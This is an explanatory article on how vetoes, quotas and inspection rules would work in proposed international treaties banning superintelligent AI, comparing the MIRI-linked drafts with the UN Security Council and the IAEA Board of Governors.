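# Veto powers and voting rules in proposed international AI ban authorities

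## What an AI ban authority would vote on, and its two model institutions

An AI ban authority is a proposed international body that would enforce a prohibition on building superintelligent AI, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such body exists as of late 2026, but researchers, rather than governments, have written draft treaties. The drafts borrow mainly from the United Nations Security Council, where five states hold a veto, and the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspection agency, where no state has one.

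Two detailed drafts come from people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a fifteen-seat council that votes by majority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps much of the same text but gives the council to the United States and China, acting by consensus. Either treaty would have to create its own enforcement body, whereas the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could use the IAEA, which was already more than a decade old when that treaty needed inspectors.

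### The decisions, in order

Under both drafts, monitoring of declared data centres would run continuously without further votes. The council's first real decision comes when one state suspects another of hiding something and requests a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. Both drafts give the host 24 hours to open the site once the council orders the inspection. That deadline does little good if the council takes three weeks to decide, so the voting rule matters as much as the deadline. Both drafts also let the inspected state approve the inspectors, which gives it a small power of refusal outside the council.

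If inspectors find undeclared chips, someone must make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that the state has broken its obligations. The drafts treat unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt at superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose. The accused state can still dispute the facts. In both drafts, the states on the council settle that dispute, and the technical staff supply documents and recommendations.

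Penalties depend on that finding. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft and Scher and colleagues list the same four: extra monitoring or restrictions, surrender of AI hardware, sanctions, and "Protective Actions", their term for measures that can extend to sabotage or military strikes on a facility. The council may "require" monitoring and surrender of hardware, but it can only "call for" sanctions and "recommend" Protective Actions, so individual governments would have to carry out those heavier penalties.

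Other votes concern the ban's scope, including its training thresholds, which limit the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Both drafts set the main threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a threshold left unchanged for two years would allow models as capable as those that take 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today. The drafts would restrict research partly to slow this trend, and they let the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, change the threshold immediately in an emergency. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

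A carve-out is permission for an activity that the ban would otherwise forbid. The drafts give safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, and would allow some carve-outs above the main threshold. The power to grant carve-outs is more sensitive than these examples suggest, because a generous carve-out may let one state do lawfully what another would have to do in secret.

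The last group of decisions covers amending or ending the treaty. Technical definitions can change by a lighter procedure, while changes to the treaty's purpose or voting rules need a formal amendment. A state can also leave, though both drafts ask for twelve months' notice. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes that year as time to make sure the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. A state does not need a council vote to leave, so any voting rule binds only the states that stay.

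### Quota, default outcome, veto and blocking minority

The quota is the number of votes, or the total voting weight, needed to pass a decision. In a council of *n* members with one vote each, where *q* must vote yes, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block a decision by withholding their votes. If that number is one, every member has a veto, the power to block a decision alone. This is what consensus means in practice, since *q* equals *n*. If the number is more than one but less than half the council, a group of that size is a blocking minority. A simple majority rule in a council with an odd number of seats allows no blocking minority if everyone votes, because defeating a proposal also takes a majority.

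A treaty can also give a veto to some members and not others, by requiring their particular votes on top of the quota.

The political difference between a veto and a blocking minority is larger than one would expect from the vote counts. A veto holder can block a decision alone, while a state that relies on a blocking minority has to find partners, keep them through the vote, and usually give them something in return. Those partners must publicly take its side in a matter where it may well be guilty.

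A veto protects the default outcome, which is what happens if the council decides nothing. If an inspection needs a vote to begin, a veto protects the suspect. If a carve-out or a repeal needs a vote, a veto protects the ban, since one cautious state can keep it in force against all the others. If an inspection went ahead unless the council voted to stop it, a veto would protect the inspection. Saying that an authority "has a veto" is therefore not very informative unless one also says which decisions it covers and what the default is for each.

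An agency's failure to act can change the status quo. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a state that reports a planned training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may treat thirty days without a reply as approval, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. Emergency thresholds also lapse after thirty days. If the emergency change tightened the thresholds, as the draft's reference to a security risk implies, inaction favours the developer in both cases.

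### The Security Council

The United Nations Charter sets the Council at fifteen members. Article 23 names five permanent ones: the Republic of China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The People's Republic of China now holds the Chinese seat, and Russia holds the Soviet one. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, which is largely why other institutions send their hardest cases there.

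Article 27 gives each Council member one vote. Procedural matters need nine votes in favour, from any members. All other matters need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". That phrase creates the veto, although the word appears nowhere in the Charter. Read literally, it would let a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining, but the Council has long allowed resolutions to pass when a permanent member abstains, so in practice a veto requires a vote against. Even if all five permanent members vote yes, a resolution needs votes from at least four of the ten elected members, so seven elected members acting together can stop any resolution.

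The veto applies to the decisions that would matter most to an AI ban authority. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, any permanent member can block a finding that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39), the cutting of trade and communications (Article 41) and the use of force (Article 42). A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which covers investigation and peaceful settlement, but not from decisions under Chapter VII. An accused permanent member may therefore have to abstain from a vote on investigating its conduct but can still veto the sanctions.

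Each permanent member can block any change to these rules, including the abolition of its own veto. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of all UN members, including every permanent member of the Council, must ratify it. Article 109 allows a general review conference, which no permanent member can stop from meeting because the Council's part is a vote of "any nine members". However, all five permanent members must still ratify any change the conference recommends.

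The UN Charter can be amended when the five permanent members of the Security Council don't object. An amendment that took effect in 1965 enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. The ten elected members can now reach that number on their own, which the previous six could not, but they can use this strength only on procedural matters.

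### The IAEA Board of Governors

The IAEA Statute of 1956 fills the Board by formula and names no state as a permanent member. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The Statute divides the world into eight regions, and the Board also designates the most advanced member from any region that has none of those ten. The General Conference, where all members sit, elects 22 more, twenty by fixed regional shares and two that rotate among groups of regions. The Board therefore has 32 seats plus one for each region missing from the top ten. Its usual size of 35 corresponds to three such regions.

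A designated seat lasts one year, but the Board can renew it without limit. Elected members serve two years and can't stand again in the same category for the following term. The technically leading states therefore stay on the Board while the elected majority turns over. In principle, a state that fell behind technically would lose its designated seat, which can't happen to a permanent member of the Security Council. A similar formula for AI would presumably seat the United States and China without naming either.

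Each governor has one vote and nobody has a veto. Most decisions, including non-compliance findings, need a majority of those present and voting. Setting the amount of the budget needs a two-thirds majority. The same article lets a simple majority add further categories of questions to the two-thirds rule, so a majority could give a minority the power to block those decisions.

On the Security Council, an elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no vote, because a decision still needs nine votes in favor. The IAEA Board counts only members "present and voting," which is usually read to exclude those that abstain, so abstentions lower the number of votes needed. If ten of the 35 governors abstain, thirteen votes carry a decision. The Board also needs a quorum of two-thirds of its members, or 24 of 35, so twelve absentees could prevent it from deciding anything.

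| Decision | Votes needed | Smallest group that can vote it down or refuse ratification, with full participation |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council, procedural | 9 of 15 | Any 7 members |
| Security Council, all other matters | 9 of 15, with the permanent five concurring | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members |
| IAEA Board, most matters | Majority of those present and voting | 18 of 35 |
| IAEA Board, budget | Two-thirds of those present and voting | 12 of 35 |
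| Amendment of the UN Charter | Two-thirds of the Assembly, then ratification by two-thirds of members, including the permanent five | 1 permanent member, or just over a third of members |
| Amendment of the IAEA Statute | Two-thirds of the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of members | Just over a third of members |

The two bodies differ perhaps most deeply in their amendment rules. An amendment to the IAEA Statute binds every member once two-thirds have accepted it, and a member that objects, even a great power, can only withdraw. The founding conditions differed in the same way. The United Nations Charter could not enter into force until all five permanent members had ratified it. The Statute needed eighteen ratifications, including any three from a list of five states (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States), so none of the five could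 have blocked the agency's creation alone.

### How the veto returns at the last step

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board can curtail assistance and ask for the return of nuclear material and equipment. For persistent violations, the General Conference can suspend a member's privileges by a two-thirds majority, on the Board's recommendation.

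These penalties hurt a country that depends on the agency for reactor fuel or technical help, but they barely affect one that built its own programme, as every great power did. Only the Security Council can impose a binding trade embargo or authorise force. Eighteen governors can find a permanent member, or a state under its protection, in breach of its obligations over that member's objection, but under Article 27 the member can then veto any binding Council measure by itself. The Board must report the breach to the Council, but neither treaty obliges the Council to act on the report, so by default nothing further happens.

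The other legal routes also lead back to the Security Council. The General Assembly receives the report too, but it can only recommend sanctions, and Article 12 of the Charter forbids even that while the Council is dealing with the case, unless the Council asks. A dispute over the Statute can go to the International Court of Justice, but if a state ignores the judgment, the winning side's recourse under Article 94 is to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary" act. Suspension and expulsion from the UN both require a Council recommendation.

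An AI ban authority modelled on the Board would inherit this structure if it left sanctions to the Security Council. No state could veto a finding, but any of the five permanent members could veto a binding penalty. Governments that wanted to impose their own sanctions could still cite the official finding, but removing the veto from the new council's rules would only move it to a later stage. Both AI drafts partly avoid this problem because they list an appeal to the Security Council as one step among several and let states take Protective Actions without its approval.

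### How a dominant member can shield itself

A veto is the most visible protection, and its visibility is a disadvantage for the state that uses it. Several other arrangements can provide similar protection.

A state with a guaranteed seat sees the evidence in every case, takes part in drafting every text and never has to sit out a term while its rivals remain, though the seat gives it no power to block decisions. On the IAEA Board, the sitting members also judge which states count as "most advanced", so they have a say in their own renewal.

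A blocking minority can protect a state that has enough dependable friends, and a higher quota makes that minority easier to assemble. Twelve of the 35 governors can block any question that needs a two-thirds majority. If they are willing to walk out, the same number can block any other question by leaving the meeting without a quorum. A dominant state with many trading partners and military allies may therefore come close to having a veto.

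Control of appointments gives governments influence before a case reaches a vote. The General Assembly appoints the UN Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so each permanent member can veto a candidate. The IAEA Board appoints the Director General with the General Conference's approval, and no member has a veto. Whoever holds either post decides where to direct the staff's attention and how firmly to word their reports. The UN Charter and the IAEA Statute both forbid officials to take instructions from governments, but an official who wants a second term has reason to avoid offending the governments that control reappointment.

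A state can also apply pressure more slowly, by withholding its contributions. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its unpaid contributions reach two full years' worth. The article doesn't affect votes in the Security Council, so a permanent member could stop paying entirely and keep its veto. The IAEA Statute is stricter because a member that far behind loses its vote throughout the agency, but it too allows almost two years of arrears first. An authority would be more exposed to this pressure under the design of Scher and colleagues, in which members of the Executive Council pay for the whole regular budget. With two members on that council, either could leave the inspectors badly short of funds without casting a vote.

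Finally, the rules themselves can exempt a state, so that no vote about it arises. The IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only for projects that the agency assists and arrangements where the parties ask for inspection. A state that seeks neither assistance nor inspection has no duty to accept inspectors under the Statute alone, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later gave nuclear-weapon states a separate status. The AI drafts contain a milder clause of this type, which lets inspectors treat data centres differently according to how sensitive they are for national security. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres, but hold that some verification would still be necessary, on terms that the council's members would work out with the owners.

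## The case for giving the great powers a veto

Supporters of a great-power veto argue that a ban on superintelligence would fail if the United States or China stayed out, because either could build the forbidden systems and nobody could easily stop it. In their view, rules that those two governments would reject are useless, however fair they look, and neither would join without a veto. The governments that designed the UN Security Council made a similar argument in 1945.

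### The reasons given at San Francisco

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the UN Security Council's voting rule at Yalta in February 1945, and many smaller states disliked it. On 7 June, the four sponsors of the conference that wrote the UN Charter (Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States) answered those states in a joint statement, which France endorsed.

The UN Charter's sponsors defended the veto mainly on the ground that the permanent members had the chief responsibility for keeping the peace. They thought it unreasonable to expect a state to meet that responsibility by acting on a decision it had opposed. They also presented the veto as less restrictive than older practice. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had generally required unanimity in its council, so almost any member could block a decision. The Charter cut the number of vetoes to five, and under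 the original seven-vote rule the five could pass nothing without the votes of at least two elected members.

The veto over investigations was harder to justify. Smaller states could see why a great power might insist on a say before it went to war, but an inquiry did not commit anyone to fight. The sponsors replied that an inquiry could begin a "chain of events" ending in enforcement, because a Council that had investigated and found a danger would then have to act on it. They therefore wanted the veto to cover investigations as well as enforcement. Australia led an attempt to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The Yalta formula did keep one limit on the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain from votes under Chapter VI.

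Edward Stettinius, the US Secretary of State, defended the veto by arguing that if one of the five permanent members became an aggressor, a major war would follow whatever the Council's voting rules were. A majority vote for force against such a state would not have restrained it, and might have committed everyone else to the war.

### From 1945 to the AI drafts

Scher and colleagues base their case on a similar judgement about power. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but others continued, the next developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. The ban therefore needs both countries at the start and nearly everyone else soon after. The draft relies on the United States and China to bring in the rest by offering security and access to AI infrastructure,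 and by imposing sanctions where offers fail. Its Article I also allows only parties to the agreement to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, which gives other countries a further reason to join.

They add that a small council is also practical, because fewer governments have to agree before the rules can change. As a rough illustration, if decisions require consensus and each member independently objects to one proposal in ten, a council of two passes 81 per cent of proposals, a council of five 59 per cent and a council of seven 48 per cent. The true decline would probably be gentler, because allies tend to object together. Even so, every new member with a veto makes the authority slower to change its rules, and the draft expects its thresholds to need frequent revision.

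Consensus also protects the ban itself, because neither government can weaken a limit by amendment unless the other agrees. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength. It is the part of their case that relies least on great-power privilege, because a cautious China could hold a reckless United States to the existing rules, or the other way round.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) uses wartime alliances to explain why two rivals would sign in the first place. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. The essay argues that the two AI powers could work together in the same way if one were fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other had enough doubt to hesitate.

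Wartime alliances usually act by agreement among their main members, so the comparison fits a council that acts by consensus. It fits the policing of outsiders best. If the United States and China had to stop a third country's project, they would carry most of the burden, and the 1945 argument about responsibility would apply almost unchanged. But the alliances that the essay describes faced an outside enemy, while the members of an AI council may themselves be the most likely violators, since they have the most chips and the most skilled researchers. A veto would let them block investigations of themselves as well as refuse to join an operation, as a wartime ally could. MIRI concedes that the threat is not external in the way a hostile state is. An AI ban might also have to last decades, and MIRI concedes that coalitions last only as long as the threat that created them.

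### What the two-member council controls

Article III of the draft creates a council of the United States and China, which other states may later join. The expected candidates are states with great power or particular leverage over AI development, but MIRI's 2026 summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two countries. The council approves challenge inspections, sets policy and the budget, and oversees the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips and check how their owners use them. It also appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General.

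Each member has two separate powers to refuse. The first is over the council's own acts: "proactive" decisions need consensus, and without it nothing changes. The second is over the technical body, whose decisions either member can veto. The staff can therefore act quickly, including by making thirty-day emergency changes to the rules, but only within limits that both governments tolerate. (Inspectors from both countries must also approve medium-sized training runs, wherever they take place.)

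If China ignores a proposal before the council, the proposal fails, but a decision that the technical body has authority to make stands until China vetoes it. Delegating more decisions to that body would therefore preserve both vetoes while making them more visible, because a government would have to object openly to stop something already under way. The draft allows the council to delegate in this way, but it reserves decisions on challenge inspections for the council, where a government can block them by staying silent.

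Recall has a similar bias. If removing the Director-General is a proactive decision, as it seems to be, it requires both governments to agree, so either can keep in office someone the other no longer trusts. Appointment also requires both to agree, so the technical body could be left without a head.

### The comparison with the nuclear agency

The draft states that its council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no board of governors, so the phrase evidently refers to the IAEA Board, which the council resembles only slightly.

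| | Council in Scher and colleagues | IAEA Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China at first | Usually 35, some designated for technical standing and most elected |
| Finding a member in breach | Apparently both members, including the accused | A majority of those present and voting |
| Choosing the head of staff | The council alone | The Board, with the approval of the General Conference |
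| Amending the founding text | Consensus of the council | Two-thirds of the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of members |

Both bodies seat the technically leading states and supervise an expert staff. But they have opposite rules on vetoes, because the draft's council apparently can't find against either founder without that founder's consent.

Even the Security Council is stricter in one respect, because the draft has no equivalent of the Chapter VI abstention rule. Such a rule would be hard to add to a council with only two members, because if the accused abstained, the accuser would decide the case alone. A majority rule wouldn't help either, because it would require both votes. A two-member council can let either government act alone or require both to agree, and neither arrangement produces a neutral judge.

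The better comparison is the bilateral arms treaties that Scher and colleagues cite in the same passage: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the START treaties on strategic weapons. Under those agreements, each side monitored the other and decided for itself whether to stay, and nobody expected an international council to rule against a superpower.

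That comparison supports the draft's general approach but weakens its case for a veto over inspections. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to eighteen inspections a year without needing the other's approval for each one. The draft already caps challenge inspections at twenty a year in any one country. It could have let each founder order a share of those twenty on its own and required consensus only for penalties. New START inspections were limited to declared bases, though. A government could accept those and still sensibly refuse to grant a right to enter any suspected building, which would be a much larger concession for its military.

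### A blocked inspection, step by step

Suppose American satellites find a building in western China with a large power supply and heavy cooling equipment. China's register of chip clusters does not list the building, and analysts think it holds the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At half their rated speed, these chips would pass the draft's main threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. Some thirty models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to an estimate that MIRI cites.

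Suppose the United States asks for a challenge inspection under Article X. The council could request more information, propose the inspection or drop the matter. China votes no, the request fails, and the 24-hour deadline for opening the site never starts. The draft would let other states watch the site and let officials search people and vehicles leaving it during those 24 hours. Both powers depend on the council's decision, so the occupants can move equipment without being searched.

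**Independent verification.** Article X.4 now matters most. The United States and China each run their own verification programmes, and the technical body must give both everything it receives or produces. American analysts could check the building against China's chip register, which China must update at least every 90 days, and against its advance notices of chip transfers. They could also look for gaps in manufacturers' sales records. China has promised not to interfere with satellites and other remote monitoring or conceal activities from them. The draft also requires governments to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which would cover a Chinese engineer who reported the building.

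The treaty requires this flow of information, so a council vote can't easily cut it off. That is an advantage over an arrangement in which a blocked inspection ends the inquiry. To prove a violation, the United States also needs to show only that an undeclared cluster exceeds sixteen H100-equivalents, whatever its owners use it for. But power lines and heat don't reliably distinguish AI chips from other computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence services may be unable to see inside rival military facilities, where a careful government would presumably put such a cluster.

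China's refusal is evidence of a violation, but its strength depends on how often an innocent government would refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that American analysts put the chance of a violation at 20 per cent before the vote, and that a guilty China would refuse 95 per cent of the time. If an innocent China would refuse only one request in ten, the refusal raises the estimate to about 70 per cent. If it would refuse half of them, say to protect military secrets, the estimate rises only to about 32 per cent. In general, a veto that needs no explanation makes it easier for an innocent government to refuse, so any refusal is weaker evidence of a violation.

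The United States can also open a dispute under Article XI. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. By the end of the fifth day, the supposed cluster could have passed the main threshold twice. If Washington isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the council to settle the matter, and the council can ask the technical body for documents or closed technical sessions. MIRI writes that the council may serve here as a "neutral arbitrator". That is plausible in a dispute between Brazil and Indonesia, but in this one the arbitrators are the United States and China themselves.

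The draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word. An American lawyer might argue that a finding of violation is reactive and so needs less than consensus. With two members, the only lower threshold is a single vote, which would let either Washington or Beijing find the other in violation on its own. Neither would sign on those terms, so the sensible reading is that a finding needs both votes. Without a finding, the council cannot order China to surrender hardware.

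The United States can still act outside the council. It can impose its own sanctions, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the Security Council, though China can veto any binding measure there. If the United States has "credible evidence" that China is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII lets it take Protective Actions without anyone's approval. The evidence needn't show intent, because the draft treats unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

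Those actions must be necessary, proportionate and, except in an emergency, a last resort. The acting state must publish its reasons and targets as soon as security permits, and say what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate against it. It is hard to imagine China or the United States keeping that promise if the other struck its territory.

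The draft justifies these actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies to armed attacks. A hidden data centre isn't an armed attack, so many governments would dispute the legal basis. A promise in a new treaty would not settle the question, because under Article 103 Charter obligations take priority over those in other agreements.

The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. If the United States disabled the building, it could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly, just as China had vetoed the inspection that might have made the attack unnecessary.

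If the United States concluded that the agreement was worthless, it could leave, but only after a year's notice. During that year it would have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody that the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. China sits on the council, so it would have a say in where American chips went. The United States would be dismantling its AI industry while the building it suspected kept running. Even after leaving, it could face Protective Actions if others had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

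These terms make sense against a state that leaves in order to race, but they offer very little to one that leaves because another state cheated. The United States might ignore them in practice. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and a US government convinced that China was building superintelligence would hardly disarm first.

### Do these remedies answer the objection?

The obvious objection to the draft is that each founder can block an inspection of itself. Its defenders can reply that no voting rule would have got inspectors into the building. Even if fourteen of fifteen states had voted for the inspection, Chinese soldiers could still have kept them out. The United States' real protection is its own intelligence and its ability to retaliate, and the draft leaves both intact. A council that claimed more authority than it had might only encourage other states to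 rely on it.

That reply is right about physical force. The veto protects a founder more from an official finding than from discovery, because a suspicious great power keeps its means of detection even if the council deadlocks. A violator must also consider that a rival may act alone.

The problem is that there are few steps between discovering a banned project and sabotaging it. An inspection would let outsiders check an intelligence claim before anyone acted on it. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that its intelligence agencies had confidently described but that turned out not to exist. Without an inspection, other governments must choose between an American account and a Chinese denial, and those that trade heavily with China have good reason to wait for better evidence. While they wait, any American sanctions are weaker because other countries haven't joined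 them.

Force is least credible in this case. To show that states act against dangerous programmes, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. For North Korea, which tested a nuclear device in 2006, they cite sanctions, which they accept did not stop its programme. China has far more to retaliate with than North Korea had, so it might judge an American threat to bomb the building a bluff, especially if it believed that success would bring a decisive advantage.

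The outside remedies give each founder a way to discover cheating and some power to punish it, but they don't replace the inspection. Between two nuclear powers, they probably work best as a background threat that makes both governments reluctant to use their vetoes. That is a reasonable hope if both fear superintelligence, but the draft has no good way to deal with a government that has stopped fearing it.

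New AI chips could carry locks that shut them down unless several parties regularly renew their approval. Scher and colleagues mention such locks, but only as a barrier to withdrawal, and leave them out of the draft. If the chips in the suspected building had these locks, the United States could withhold its approval until the chips switched off. Requiring consensus would then favour the suspicious side, because the chips would switch off without an agreement to keep them running. The locks would not affect older chips or chips from a secret factory, and they would let each government damage the other's economy over a false suspicion.

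### What the arrangement leaves to other states

The remedies are much weaker for everyone else. Suppose Brazil suspects an American site. It can raise a concern, demand an explanation within five days and request an inspection, but the United States can block the inspection. Brazil has no right to the complete information that the technical body gives the two founders. Article XII gives Brazil the same legal right to take Protective Actions as the United States, but Brazil could not realistically sabotage an American data centre and would suffer badly if it tried.

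Brazil has no vote on the council. If the two founders, the United States and China, agree that Brazil has violated the agreement, they can order it to surrender AI hardware and recommend Protective Actions against it. Brazil can dispute their evidence, but the council also decides that dispute. Either founder can block an inspection anywhere, so the veto protects their allies as well as themselves. China could block an inspection of Pakistan, for example, and the United States could block one of Britain.

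Third states have just as little say over the rules. The council may invite selected states to its deliberations and show them sensitive information, but the invited states don't vote. Every party may propose amendments, which the council may ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. An amendment takes effect once the council's members agree on it, and the other parties don't have to ratify it. Two governments could therefore rewrite every party's obligations, and a state that objected could leave only on the withdrawal terms already described.

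Scher and colleagues would answer that these states still gain a lot, since superintelligence built anywhere would endanger them and they could not stop it alone. Smaller states accepted the Security Council for a similar reason. But their position under this proposal is weaker than it was in 1945, when the elected members had votes and the great powers needed some of them. *Article III* of the draft treaty that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restores something like that arrangement, with five permanent seats and ten elected ones.

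An authority can also combine elected seats with vetoes. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for countries to act together, rather than alone, to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. The plan begins with national laws and institutions, then adds international ones to keep those controls in place. Its proposed international commission would reportedly have a board modelled on the Security Council, with vetoes for permanent members. If the board also followed the Council's voting rules, elected members acting together could block a decision that the great powers agreed on, but they could not inspect a permanent member against its will.

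Such a board would also have to decide who deserves a permanent seat, and the UN Security Council's 1945 list is a poor guide to AI. It would give vetoes to France and Russia, though neither leads in AI as the United States and China do. The most advanced AI chips depend on TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan, and on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses. Defenders of the veto want the rules to reflect which states could wreck the ban by refusing to cooperate, and by that standard the Netherlands may have a better claim to a permanent seat than France.

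## The case for equal votes, rotating seats and recusal

Opponents of a great-power veto start from the old legal principle that "no one can be judge in his own suit". The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court, used those words in 1925 when it applied the principle to a council of states. The League Council had to settle the border between Turkey and British-run Iraq, and its usual unanimity rule would have let Britain or Turkey reject any line it disliked. The Court advised that the other members still had to agree unanimously, but that the two parties' votes would not count.

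The principle also protects countries that comply. If a council cannot find China in breach without China's vote, the United States learns nothing when the council fails to do so, since the result would be the same whether or not China had cheated. The United States would be much more reassured if the council could have found China in breach but declined to after seeing the evidence. A great power that means to comply therefore loses a way to reassure others by keeping a veto, at least if it trusts the other governments to judge honestly.

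A second argument is that if every state accepts the same ban on superintelligence, no state should be able to stop the others from enforcing it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed unequal duties from the start, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. A ban on superintelligence has no such exception. The argument's weakness is that the United States would lose much of an industry under the ban, while a country without data centres would lose almost nothing.

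### Fifteen seats with one vote each

Article III of the treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 comes close to this model. It reserves seats for the permanent five and fills the other ten by electing five members a year to two-year terms, with a fair geographic spread. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. A challenge inspection needs a majority, and appointing or recalling the Director-General needs two-thirds.

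If all fifteen members vote, eight votes are enough to open an inspection. The permanent five cannot block one unless three elected members join them. Appointing a Director-General takes ten votes, so six members can block an appointment, and the permanent five would need only one elected member to join them. The ten elected members could also appoint someone whom all five permanent members opposed, which could not happen with the UN Secretary-General.

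In the case of the suspected data centre in western China, suppose Britain and France side with the United States, and Russia with China. The United States then needs five of the ten elected members to get its inspection, and China needs six to stop it. China could have lawfully refused the inspection under the two-member council. Here it could still keep the inspectors out, but it would be defying an order that at least eight governments had approved, so other governments would find sanctions easier to justify. The council would also review any American strike on the building, and the United States could not veto a finding that the strike had been unnecessary.

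One opponent can still cause delay. The council must first seek consensus on matters of substance, and it votes only if 24 hours pass without agreement. If that rule covers inspections, as it appears to, China could delay the vote by a day and then take another day to admit inspectors. Those two days would be almost long enough for the chips in the example to pass the main training threshold.

### A majority of whom?

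The drafters did not specify whether "a majority" means a majority of all fifteen members or only of those who attend. Because ten members make a quorum, the first reading requires eight votes and the second could require as few as six.

| | All 15 attend and vote | 10 attend, majority of all members | 10 attend, majority of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to open an inspection | 8 | 8 | 6 |
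| No votes that stop an inspection | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Votes to appoint a Director-General | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| No votes that stop an appointment | 6 | 1 | 4 |

If the required majority is based only on members present, a meeting of ten could send inspectors into a military site with six votes, or 40 per cent of the council. If those ten included the permanent five, the five could tie the vote and stop the inspection without any other support. If the majority is based on all members, a meeting of ten could appoint a Director-General only unanimously, so any member present could block the appointment.

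A lawyer could defend either reading. The same article requires a majority of "members present and voting" to change the treaty's technical limits, which suggests that the drafters omitted the phrase elsewhere on purpose. But *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the annotated version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that the voting procedures follow the IAEA Statute. The IAEA Board counts only members present and voting. The annotations also describe the technical changes as needing a majority of council members, without mentioning attendance.

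The quorum creates a further weakness. Voting down an inspection at a full meeting takes eight members, but six can stop all business by staying away. The permanent five would therefore need only one other member to block an inspection by boycott.

These mistakes would be hard to correct after signature. No state has a veto in the council, but any party can block an amendment to the treaty, including a change to the voting procedures. All parties must accept an amendment, or, if the council recommends it, it passes after 90 days unless a party rejects it. Requiring unanimity protects the ban from a majority that wants to weaken it, but it also lets any state that benefits from an unclear rule block a correction.

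### From fifteen seats to two

Two months later, Scher and colleagues proposed the two-member council instead, citing the balance of power and the flexibility of a small body. The commentary to the September draft had already named a two-country start as an alternative, because each side would give up the least autonomy and secrecy, and other states could join later. The draft used the wider council to illustrate a world in which leaders of many countries had recognised the danger.

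The two drafts therefore seem to differ more in the political situation they are designed for than in their standard of fairness. If the US and Chinese governments are alarmed but most others are not, a council that needs the other governments' votes might fail to order inspections that both founders want. If most governments are alarmed, letting only two of them decide wastes the support of the rest.

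The September draft's reason for seating the permanent five is less convincing. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that they were also the five original nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argues that the treaty would probably have failed without them as central partners. But China and France joined only in 1992, so the treaty survived its first 22 years in force without them. It depended heavily on the United States and the Soviet Union. By the same reasoning, an AI treaty could not do without the United States and China, but it might well work without a guaranteed seat for France.

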